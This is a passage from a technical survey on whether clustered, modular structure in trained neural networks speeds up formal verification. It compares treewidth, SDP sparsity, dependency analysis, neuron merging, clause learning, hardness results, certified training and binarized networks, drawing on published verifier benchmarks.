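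The networks that Golechha and colleagues trained for separation come much closer, but their score can understate the strength of the remaining connections between clusters. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections cross between clusters, and a score of 0.99 means that these have 1% of the total squared weight. If all the internal weights have one size and all the crossing weights another, the crossing weights are about 6% as large as the internal ones. There are three times as many crossing weights, so they make up about 15% of the total absolute weight, which is what the error bound depends on.

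The verifier can tighten the bound by replacing each signal from another cluster with a constant near the middle of that signal's range, instead of with zero. B then becomes the largest distance between a signal and its constant. If no signal moves more than 0.1 from its constant, the error in the first example falls from 0.75 to 0.075. This could work well when the allowed inputs differ only slightly, but such queries also have fewer unstable neurons and are already easier to verify.

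Limiting the size of the weights could matter as much as separating the clusters, because if L is below 1, the bound never exceeds δB/(1 − L), however deep the network is. With L = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, that limit is 0.1.

### Treewidth and the chain of layers

The algorithms that exploit small treewidth keep track of only a few variables at each boundary between parts of a formula. To apply this idea to a network, we can draw a point for each neuron and a line between any two neurons that appear in the same constraint. The constraint on a ReLU neuron contains that neuron and all its input neurons, so a neuron with 256 inputs creates a line between every pair of those inputs.

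This makes the treewidth of a dense network large. Suppose three layers of 256 neurons follow one another, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the neighbouring layers. All 512 neurons in the first two layers are then joined to one another, because those in the second layer take input from all of the first and feed together into the third. A group of 512 mutually connected points has a treewidth of 511. An algorithm that stored every on/off combination at such a boundary would need far too much memory.

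Treewidth also doesn't depend on the size of the weights. A connection with a weight of 0.001 adds the same edges to the graph as one with a weight of 1, so clusters with many weak links between them don't reduce treewidth. Removing the weak links would help, but clusters that receive all the same inputs would still share a large boundary at the input layer.

Small treewidth would also be less useful for networks than for Boolean formulas. A Boolean variable at a boundary has two possible values, but an activation can be any number in a range, so the algorithm has to store a function instead of a short table. That function can be complicated even in a narrow network. The expression 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it repeatedly takes two neurons per layer and doubles the number of linear pieces each time, so 20 layers produce more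 than a million.

Some verifiers exploit a sparse constraint graph, but they solve an approximate problem using semidefinite programming, a form of optimization that constrains the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. One such verifier, DeepSDP, replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that the function always satisfies. It combines these inequalities with the input set and the property in one large matrix. If a solver can choose the free numbers in this matrix so that no eigenvalue is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the query stays undecided, because the inequalities allow behaviour that the real network can't produce.

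The time this takes grows at least as fast as the cube of the matrix's size. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) found that most of the matrix's entries are zero, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. The rest form overlapping blocks along the diagonal, plus a border. This pattern lets a verifier split one large constraint into several smaller ones, and Newton and Papachristodoulou report a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy.

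In *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) proved that such a decomposition works for every DeepSDP problem, including properties that relate the output to the input. They trained networks to predict the motion of a cart with a pole balanced on it, then chained copies together to predict several steps ahead. A three-step network has 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons, which gives a matrix with 485 rows. Their first decomposition reduces this to matrices of at most 121 rows, each covering two neighbouring layers and the last one. A further decomposition reduces the maximum to 81. If the work grows with the cube of a matrix's size, solving the smaller matrices would take about a twentieth of the work, not counting the work of linking them.

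The results also depended heavily on the solver. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on the three-step network, but after Xue and colleagues rewrote its problems in an equivalent form, the dual, it often ran more than ten times faster. It was then faster than the first decomposition in nearly all the tests with 40-neuron layers, and faster than the further decomposition on sufficiently shallow networks. The further decomposition still scaled best as the networks became deeper. Wide layers remain a problem because neither decomposition divides a layer.

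This structure comes from the architecture, so the zeros are in the same places whatever the network has learned. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) also attributes most of the sparsity it exploits to the sequence of layers, and it shows on random networks that the method scales. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies a similar decomposition to bounding how quickly a network's output can change. Verifiers can evidently use the chain of layers, but their success is not evidence about clusters that form in training.

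### Dependencies between neurons

Some verifiers benefit from dependencies between neurons, where fixing the state of one unstable neuron forces the state of another. In the two-neuron example at the start, x₄ could be on only if x₃ was on too, which ruled out one of the four on/off patterns. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presents Venus, a verifier that looks for these dependencies.

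For two neurons in the same layer, Venus sets the weighted sum of one to zero and bounds the weighted sum of the other, then does the reverse. The signs of these bounds determine which combinations of states are impossible. For neurons in consecutive layers, Venus checks what happens to the later one when the earlier one is off. For example, if the later neuron subtracts the earlier neuron's output from a value that is never negative, switching the earlier neuron off forces the later one on.

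Botoeva and colleagues prove that checking consecutive layers is enough to capture all dependencies between different layers, because a dependency between distant layers follows from a chain of shorter ones. Venus repeats the analysis during the search, since each decision tightens the bounds on the remaining neurons and can create dependencies that did not exist at the start. Venus adds each dependency it finds as a constraint to a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

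A single dependency removes a quarter of all patterns, but the effect of several depends on how they are arranged. If 40 neurons form 20 separate pairs with one dependency each, 3²⁰ patterns remain, which is about 3.5 billion, or roughly 300 times fewer than the 2⁴⁰ possible without dependencies. If the 40 neurons form a chain in which each one being on forces the next one on, 41 patterns remain.

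Such a chain is close to the opposite of modularity, because it reduces the work through constraints between neurons rather than through the absence of constraints between groups. A network could have both, with strong dependencies inside its clusters and none between them. The n-cut and Q can't identify this arrangement because they are calculated from weights, and a weight between two neurons doesn't necessarily create a dependency.

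Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reported that it was at least ten times faster than competing verifiers. But Venus also splits the input set and uses a good method for bounding neurons, so not all of the gain comes from dependencies. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later used dependencies to guide a verifier's choice of which neuron to branch on.

### Merging similar neurons

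A verifier can use a cluster of neurons that behave alike even if the cluster is strongly connected to the rest of the network. It can merge the neurons into one and analyse the smaller network, as long as it accounts for how that network differs from the original.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, the original's doesn't either. For example, suppose two neurons read the non-negative values u and v:

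a = ReLU(2u + v), b = ReLU(u + 3v), output = a + 2b

Merging a and b by taking the larger weight on each incoming connection and adding their outgoing weights gives the neuron ReLU(2u + 3v), with an outgoing weight of 3. At u = v = 1, the original output is 11 and the merged output is 15. The merged output is never lower than the original, because the new neuron's value is at least as large as both a and b.

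This rule works only if increasing either neuron increases the final output. In most networks, raising a neuron's value can increase the output along one path and decrease it along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split every neuron into up to four copies, according to the sign of its outgoing weights and the direction of its effect on the output. They can then merge any neurons of the same type in the same layer. A 300-neuron ACAS Xu network might grow to 1,200 neurons after splitting. Merging could then shrink it to as few as 24, four in each of its six hidden layers.

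A network made smaller by merging neurons may violate a property that the original satisfies. When the verifier finds a counterexample, Elboher and colleagues' method checks that input on the original network. If the original behaves correctly, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query. In most of their ACAS Xu tests, the method was significantly faster than using Marabou, its internal verifier, alone. In most cases a small version of the network was enough to answer the query.

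*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) instead merges neurons that have similar values on sample inputs. It groups the neurons in each layer with k-means, keeps one representative from each group, and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. If the neurons in a group always have equal values, merging them doesn't change the output. Otherwise merging introduces an error, which the paper bounds with a recursion much like the one for cutting weak links. The error in one layer passes through the weights to the next, where merging adds more.

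Wide MNIST networks contained the most neurons that could be merged. With six hidden layers, Ashok and colleagues could remove 6% of the neurons by merging in a network with 50 per layer and 62% in one with 1,000 per layer, while losing at most 1% of accuracy on new images. On the widest network, the verifier had not finished after an hour, but it took less than 21 minutes on the merged version. The resulting proof covers only the merged network, so it would be useful mainly to somebody willing to deploy that network instead of the original.

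They also tried to transfer proofs to the original network. The table shows their results for 200 images and a network with six layers of 300 neurons.

| Neurons removed | Images proved robust for the original network | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 48 minutes |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

Removing about 15% of the neurons saved a quarter of the time and lost only two proofs. Removing 19% lost all the proofs because the error bounds had become too loose, even though the verifier still proved the merged network robust for 196 images. This happened long before merging had much effect on accuracy, since a similar network lost only 0.2% of accuracy with 40% of its neurons removed.

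Even the successful transfers need some caution. Ashok and colleagues state that their transferred bounds are sound, but they define the distance between a neuron and its representative on sample inputs. Two neurons that agree on an image may disagree on a slightly altered version of it, and the proof has to cover every such version.

Merging may be the best use for some of the clusters that researchers have found. For example, a verifier could merge the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found in networks trained with dropout, but it would still have to prove that they remain near-copies throughout the input set.

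A verifier can remove stable neurons without causing any error. An always-off neuron contributes nothing, and an always-on neuron is linear, so the verifier can combine it with the surrounding linear steps. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) uses this to shrink a network before passing it to an existing verifier. It also converts complicated architectures into a plain sequence of layers that most tools can handle. Other papers develop abstraction further, including *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

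### Clause learning for networks

Community structure might help SAT solvers through clause learning, so the closest parallel to the industrial precedent is a verifier that learns clauses. In the SAT studies, the clauses that solvers keep tend to involve few communities. Something similar could happen in NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues' verifier, if its learned clauses mostly linked neurons in the same cluster.

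However, the parallel does not hold for NeuralSAT's initial formula, whose clauses require only that each neuron is either on or off. No clause contains two different neurons, so the formula's graph has no lines and no communities to measure. The relations between neurons are in the linear constraints, which a separate part of the verifier handles. Lines between neurons appear in the graph only as NeuralSAT learns clauses. Testing the parallel would require recording how many of the network's clusters each learned clause involves, as Newsham and colleagues did with the communities of SAT formulas.

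NeuralSAT's 53% improvement comes from adding restarts to clause learning, so it doesn't measure the effect of clause learning by itself. A restart abandons the current decisions but keeps the learned clauses, so the search can take a new route without repeating old mistakes. The hard benchmark has 60 problems about image classifiers, chosen to exclude those that leading verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 of them with restarts and 38 without, with clause learning on in both cases.

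Clause learning also looks competitive in a comparison with other tools, but its effect remains uncertain. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which had no clause learning at the time, solved all 60 problems, and MN-BaB, which also lacked it, solved 47. Duong and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned about ten of its settings for each benchmark, while they themselves had tuned none for NeuralSAT.

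They argue that clause learning becomes more valuable as networks grow. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses contained 16 neurons on average. A clause of that length can rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ on/off patterns, but that is only one in 2¹⁶ of all patterns, or about one in 65,000. This share depends on the length of the clause, not the size of the network. Clause learning therefore needs either short clauses or very many of them, and short clauses are likely only if a few neurons often suffice to settle a case.

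*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same two tools led a field of seven, with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. α,β-CROWN mainly calculates bounds very quickly on graphics processors and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. It also tightens them by adding constraints called cutting planes. Its developers say that a new method for discarding parts of the search and tightening bounds inside the network cut total running time by more than half on one family of problems. Neither tool's description mentions looking for clusters.

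Researchers continue to work on clause learning. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites DeepCDCL, another verifier built on clause learning, and a 2025 technical report by Isac, Refaeli and others proposes learning clauses from a verifier's own proofs.

### What modularity can't guarantee

Even perfect separation doesn't make verification easy in the worst case. The copying construction that Mull and colleagues used for SAT formulas also works for networks. A hundred separate copies of a network have a Q of at least 0.99, but checking whether any copy can violate a property is at least as hard as checking a single copy.

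A guarantee would therefore have to limit the difficulty of each cluster as well as the links between clusters. Limiting the number of unstable neurons in each cluster would be enough, but clusters in trained networks rarely have so few. Limiting the number of inputs might also work. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* points out that the hardness proof based on SAT uses a separate input for each Boolean variable. The proof therefore leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify.

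Small clusters are easier to verify, but only up to a point. A network with d inputs, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and ℓ layers in total (counting the output layer but not the inputs) divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions and computes a single linear function in each. A verifier can check the regions one by one. A cluster with three inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most about a million regions, which is manageable, and ten such clusters with separate inputs have at most about ten million in total. But for an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the limit is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

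*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do much better than this enumeration in general. For a fixed number of layers, the time needed grows as a power of the network's size, and the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, unless SAT is much easier than computer scientists believe. Under these assumptions, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable, which would require the exponent to be the same for every d, with d affecting only a multiplying factor.

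The proof starts from the problem of finding one point of each colour in a graph with k colours, so that all k points are joined to one another. It converts the graph into a network that has a positive output for some input exactly when such a group exists. The number of inputs grows only in proportion to k, whereas the usual hardness proofs let it grow without restriction. A fast method for networks with few inputs would therefore also find such groups quickly when k is small, which researchers consider very unlikely.

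Depth could also make a cluster hard to verify, even if the cluster has only one input and no links to other clusters. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with a single input can have a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

They also show that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Methods that bound clusters separately or cut the links between them can always return a sound bound, but unless P = NP, no fast method can return one within, say, a factor of ten of the true maximum for every network.

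These are worst-case results, and Froese and colleagues also identify a class of networks for which a related problem is easy. In input-convex networks, whose output curves only upwards as the input changes, one measure of how quickly the output can change takes polynomial time to compute. This class restricts the shape of the function and doesn't require the neurons to form clusters.

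## Which trained-in structure has shortened verification

Training a network to have sparse weights, stable neurons or binary weights has shortened verification, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. These properties tighten the verifier's bounds, reduce the number of cases or shrink the constraints. None of the experiments below varied how clustered a network was while holding these other properties fixed, so whether clustering helps is still an open question.

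### Why stability and tight bounds help

Most verifiers start by bounding the weighted sum inside each neuron. In the first hidden layer, if every input can change by up to ε, the sum can change by up to ε times the total of the absolute values of the neuron's incoming weights. In the two-neuron network from the first section, x₄ was unstable at ε = 0.6 because its sum could reach 0.2. If both its weights were 0.5 instead of 1, the sum could reach only −0.4 and the neuron would always be off.

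The verifier has to approximate an unstable neuron's ReLU with straight lines until it splits the neuron into its on and off cases. If the sum lies between −a and b, the line above the ReLU is too high by up to ab/(a + b). For x₄ with its original weights, the largest error is about 0.18 at ε = 0.6 and 0.75 at ε = 1. These errors widen the bounds in later layers, so more neurons there may appear unstable.

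### Sparse weights and stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment on training for verification, described in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, and added further steps one at a time. The verifier, which used mixed-integer linear programming, had to prove that changing every pixel of an MNIST image by up to 0.1 could not change the predicted digit.

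| Training, each row adding a step | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 3,600 s |
| L1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s | 120 s |
| Pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s | 120 s |
| Pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s | 120 s |

The average time fell by a factor of 135 with L1 regularization, but the time limit also changed, and the first row covers only 100 images. The shares of images proved robust are easier to interpret. The verifier proved 19% of images robust with a limit of one hour per image, and 82% after L1 regularization with a limit of two minutes. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

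Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity, because a linear program with fewer variables is faster to solve. But L1 regularization also lowers each neuron's total absolute weight, which tightens the bounds even if no weight becomes exactly zero. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

They then trained for stability directly. For a neuron whose sum has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, they added −tanh(1 + lu) to the training loss. A neuron is stable when both bounds have the same sign, which makes lu positive. Bounds of 1 and 2 add about −1 to the loss, while bounds of −1 and 2 add 0.76, so training pushes the two bounds to the same side of zero. This reduced the average verification time from 6.4 seconds to 0.49 and raised the share of images proved robust to 94.3%. The additional speed-up ranged from 4 to 13 times across their experiments.

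The results were weaker on CIFAR-10. The verifier proved 45.9% of images robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255, and 20.3% robust to changes of up to 8/255.

### Keeping neurons consistent

A more recent method, from *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), doesn't calculate bounds during training. It searches near each training image for the altered version that changes the neurons' values the most. The loss is lower when each layer's values are similar for the two images. Ideally, the loss would count the neurons that stay on or stay off, but gradient descent can't use a count, so the method uses the cosine similarity between the two lists of values.

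They compared this method with two kinds of adversarial training, TRADES and Madry, and with their own run of the ReLU stability method. They used the α,β-CROWN verifier with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows results on MNIST for pixel changes of up to 0.2. The small network has about 171,000 parameters and the large one nearly two million. The times exclude images for which the verifier found a counterexample.

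| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | TRADES | 99.1% | 27.7% | 85.6% | 21.6 s |
| Small | Madry | 98.3% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 33.8 s |
| Small | ReLU stability | 99.2% | 20.5% | 71.8% | 41.2 s |
| Small | Consistency | 98.9% | 68.0% | 91.8% | 8.8 s |
| Large | TRADES | 99.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 117.5 s |
| Large | Madry | 99.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 119.8 s |
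| Large | ReLU stability | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 118.3 s |
| Large | Consistency | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 71.9 s |

Consistency training gave the fastest verification for both networks, and the gain was substantial on the large one. The share of stable neurons poorly predicted the other results. The small Madry network had more than twice as many stable neurons as the TRADES network but took longer to verify. The Madry network was also less robust under attack, so more of its images may have been close to a misclassification, which makes a proof harder to find.

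Fashion-MNIST is another exception. For a small network and pixel changes of up to 0.2, consistency training made 70% of neurons stable, compared with 35% for the ReLU stability method. But verification took an average of 32 seconds instead of 22, and the verifier proved fewer images robust (46% against 54%).

Even when a large share of neurons are stable, there can be too many unstable ones for verification to finish in time. At a pixel change of 0.3, more than half the neurons in the large MNIST network were still stable after consistency training, but the verifier proved nothing within the time limit. The network's layer sizes imply about 48,000 hidden neurons, so more than 20,000 were unstable.

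The comparison with the older method also needs some caution. At a pixel change of 0.3, Xiao and colleagues had reported proofs for 80.7% of MNIST images, in 2.8 seconds on average. When Liu and colleagues tested the ReLU stability method on the small network, it reached only 3.9%, while their own method reached 47.4% on the same architecture. The two papers used different verifiers and training set-ups, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the newer paper's version of the older method was weak, perhaps because it lacked the original's L1 regularization and pruning.

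Consistency training lowered accuracy more on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the largest network reached 64.9% accuracy with consistency training and 75.5% with Madry's method. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared networks of similar accuracy, using a small CIFAR-10 network and pixel changes of up to 2/255. With both networks at 75.0% accuracy, the verifier proved 33% of images robust after consistency training and 1.5% after ReLU stability training. The starting network, which had ordinary training, was 77.6% accurate, and the verifier proved only one of its 200 images robust. However, that network was easy to fool, so most of its images were not robust in the first place.

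Networks that are easy to fool can also make verification look fast, because a counterexample can often be found quickly. For Fashion-MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the small Madry network averaged 10.4 seconds over all images, the lowest of the four networks, but the verifier proved none of its images robust. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports a fivefold speed-up from trying quick attacks before a formal proof. This is a sensible way to run a verifier, but the speed-up comes from the attacks and doesn't depend on any structure in the network.

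### Certified training

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss. The leading methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer. The loss depends on the worst output these ranges allow, so training favours weights that keep the ranges narrow, even though IBP is one of the crudest ways to calculate bounds.

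In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) re-examined these methods because earlier papers had usually reported only one setting for each. They tried 300 settings per method and dataset, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on the networks with the best trade-offs. The table shows some of these trade-offs for CIFAR-10. SABR and MTL-IBP combine IBP with adversarial training.

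| Allowed pixel change | Method | Test accuracy | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 55.3% | 34.5% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 52.6% | 35.1% |

These shares are much higher than the 45.9% and 20.3% from 2018, though the networks and time limits differ. The loss of accuracy is still severe, especially for the larger pixel change. For comparison, ordinary VGG networks in the clustering study by Filan and colleagues classified 86% to 91% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Plain IBP does about as well as the newer methods at 8/255, so progress there has largely stalled. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. Choosing them on separate images gave worse results.

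Verification was slow even for these networks, taking 1,585 hours in total for SABR with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut this to 227 hours and left the set of best trade-offs unchanged, so most of the computation had gone into queries where extra time made little difference. The study compares certified training methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much they speed up verification relative to ordinary training.

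Deshmukh and colleagues report that certified training fails on CIFAR-10, with no images proved robust at a pixel change of 0.008, or about 2/255. Their result deserves little weight against the 55.5% above because they used a different architecture and far less tuning, and some of their MNIST figures can't be right. They report that the share of images proved robust after certified training rises from 18% for pixel changes of up to 0.01 to 78% for changes of up to 0.08. The share should fall as the allowed change grows, because any proof for the larger change also covers the smaller one.

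### Networks built for easy bounds

Engineers can also choose an architecture for which good bounds are easy to compute. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, subtract the output of one subnetwork, g, from that of another, f. Both subnetworks use only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, so raising an input can never lower the output of either. If a is the corner of the input set where every input is lowest and b the corner where every input is highest, then

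f(a) − g(b) ≤ output ≤ f(b) − g(a)

The verifier only has to run the network at these two corners, however many inputs or layers it has.

The bounds depend on how training divides the function between f and g. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then fall back to 0 at x = 2. With f(x) = x and g(x) = 2·max(x − 1, 0), the bounds are −2 and 2. With f(x) = min(x, 1) and g(x) = max(x − 1, 0), they are −1 and 1. The true range is 0 to 1, but no division into two such functions gives bounds closer together than the second. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the distance between the bounds is at least the total amount by which the output rises and falls as the inputs increase, which is 2 here.

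They therefore add the distance between the bounds to the training loss. On a simple function of one variable, a small penalty reduced this distance from 1.82 to 1.02 times the output's sampled range without reducing accuracy. A penalty a hundred times larger lowered R², a measure of how well the network fits the function, from about 0.98 to 0.94.

For an eight-layer network on the same task, calculating the bounds took 0.21 milliseconds. CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, took 54 milliseconds and gave looser bounds. A more precise version, α-CROWN, took 4.3 seconds and gave bounds about 5% closer together. The calculation was therefore 256 times faster than CROWN and 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN, but all three methods were bounding the same network. The comparison shows how little computation this architecture needs, but not how long an ordinary network would take. The tests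 covered only small regression problems, and the bounds were poor for two-layer networks.

This architecture is perfectly modular, since no weights connect the two subnetworks before the final subtraction, but that is not why verification is fast. Two arbitrary subnetworks would be just as separate, and running them at two corners would prove nothing about the inputs in between. Bounding the subnetworks separately makes the bounds too wide, as it did for the two neurons with a shared input in the previous section.

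### Binarized networks

Binarized networks have the closest link to the evidence from SAT solvers because a query about them translates exactly into a Boolean formula. This is possible because their weights and hidden values are all 1 or −1. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 might be on exactly when at least two of "x₀", "not x₁" and "x₂" are true. Constraints like this, which link a neuron's state to a count, make up most of the formula.

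Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, examined why such formulas are still difficult to solve. If the neuron above is set to on and x₀ to false, the solver can infer that x₁ is false and x₂ is true. But if the neuron's state is not yet set, the solver can infer nothing from x₀, so it often has to make many decisions before it reaches a contradiction from which it can learn.

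Dense weights make the formula very large. The encoding used by Narodytska and colleagues counts a neuron's true inputs with auxiliary variables, and the number of variables grows with the number of inputs times the threshold. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs around 5,000 variables, while one with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 needs around 200. The researchers therefore allowed a third weight value, zero, and used it for weights that were small during training. They report that their approach is more than 10 to 20 times faster than earlier methods on the tested benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy.

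Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, changed both the network and the solver. Their SAT solver handles counting constraints directly, without translating them into ordinary clauses. Their training method keeps the thresholds in those constraints low and spreads zero weights evenly across layers, probably so that no layer stays dense enough to dominate the search. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, verification was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architecture, and the share of images proved robust was comparable in most cases. The two approaches differ in whether the network is binarized, in the solver and in sparsity, so most of the gain might not come from how the remaining weights are arranged.

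The gain doesn't appear to depend on clause learning either. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) used integer programming to verify binarized networks for MNIST and aircraft collision avoidance, and concluded that the shorter run time might justify the difficulty of training such networks. If binarized networks are also faster to verify with a different kind of solver, their simple constraints are a more likely explanation than the way CDCL solvers handle communities.

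These formulas have some modularity. Narodytska and colleagues describe the formula as a chain of blocks, one for each layer, that are "loosely connected" through a small fraction of the variables. They suggest that a solver could exploit this decomposition and should search from one end of the chain to the other instead of jumping between layers. They base this description on an analysis of the encoding and don't support it with a measurement of Q. The blocks also exist before training, because they follow from the sequence of layers.

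Q could be misleading for these formulas, though it would be easy to measure. The auxiliary variables for one neuron mostly share clauses with one another, so the encoding alone would probably produce many communities and a fairly high Q, even with random weights. Testing for learned structure would require comparing the trained network's formula with those of copies with shuffled weights.

Sharing calculations between neurons can also favour less modular networks. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) describes reusing calculations among neurons in the same layer as critical for efficient verification. If two neurons both contain the partial sum x₂ − x₁, the formula needs to encode it only once. Neurons in separate clusters that read different inputs would share no such sums.

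### What the leading verifiers use

The 2025 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, is recent evidence of which structure verifiers exploit. Kaulen and colleagues report that it had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended one. A tool gained 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit and lost 150 for each wrong one. Speed earned no bonus in 2025, so the ranking reflects how many queries a tool could settle in time.

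PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, calculate bounds with zonotopes, a family of symmetric shapes that can represent some relationships between neurons. NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth, use a related representation called star sets. Several of the tools also split the input set or the states of individual neurons. The published descriptions of these four tools, like those of the top two, don't mention clusters that a network has learned. The descriptions are short, so they don't rule out such a feature, but the developers clearly don't consider it important.

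These methods help explain the training results, because a verifier that relies on bounds and case splits benefits directly from narrow bounds and stable neurons but would need a new algorithm to benefit from clusters. Training for clusters might therefore have little effect with today's verifiers, even if a future one could use the clusters.

Verifiers can still handle only networks of modest size. Liu and colleagues describe their largest networks, with about two million parameters, as very close to the limits of verification tools. Four of the competition's tools entered a benchmark based on the much larger VGG-16, but they may not have been able to settle its queries. The benchmark was in the extended track because fewer than half the teams had voted to include it in the regular one.

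### Clustering and run time

A direct test would compare the n-cut or Q of trained networks with the time a verifier takes on them. None of the studies of clustering, circuits and verification discussed so far includes this comparison, though another study may. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues came closest by timing the search for certified circuits. The CIFAR-10 circuits took about three times as long to find as the traffic-sign ones, although they were smaller. However, the networks and images were different, and the times were for finding circuits, not for verifying a separate property.

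Pruning could easily produce a misleading correlation in a study that would measure n-cut and verification time together. In the plain MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues, pruning lowered the n-cut of shuffled copies almost as much as that of the networks themselves, so most of the fall came from having fewer weights. Pruning also gives a verifier smaller constraints and often tighter bounds. Among networks pruned by different amounts, those with a low n-cut would therefore probably be faster to verify, even if their clusters made no difference.

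L1 regularization may make networks easier to verify while making them less clustered. Xiao and colleagues added it first, and it made many otherwise intractable queries easy. But among the pruned MNIST networks of Filan and colleagues, those trained with L1 had a higher n-cut, meaning weaker clustering, than both the plain ones and their own shuffled copies. This evidence is indirect because the two studies used different networks and training methods, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that clustering explains the speed-up.

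The n-cut also can't explain differences between queries on the same network, because it depends only on the weights. On the large MNIST network after consistency training, the verifier proved 96.6% of images robust at a pixel change of 0.1, 46.3% at 0.2 and none at 0.3, all with the same weights. Any effect of clustering could only appear in comparisons of different networks on similar queries.

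A controlled experiment could compare two networks with the same number of connections into and out of each neuron. One network's connections would be grouped into blocks, with few between blocks, while the other's would be scattered at random. Researchers would train both to the same accuracy and robustness, then time the same verifier on the same queries. The scattered network would control for sparsity, a control the clusterability experiments have so far lacked for verification.

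Researchers should also count the unstable neurons, but adjusting for that number could hide a real effect. If blocks sped up verification by making more neurons stable, two networks with the same number of unstable neurons might take equally long to verify, even though the block structure had helped produce the stability. The unadjusted times would measure the total benefit of the blocks, and the adjusted times would indicate whether the blocks also sped up verification in some other way.
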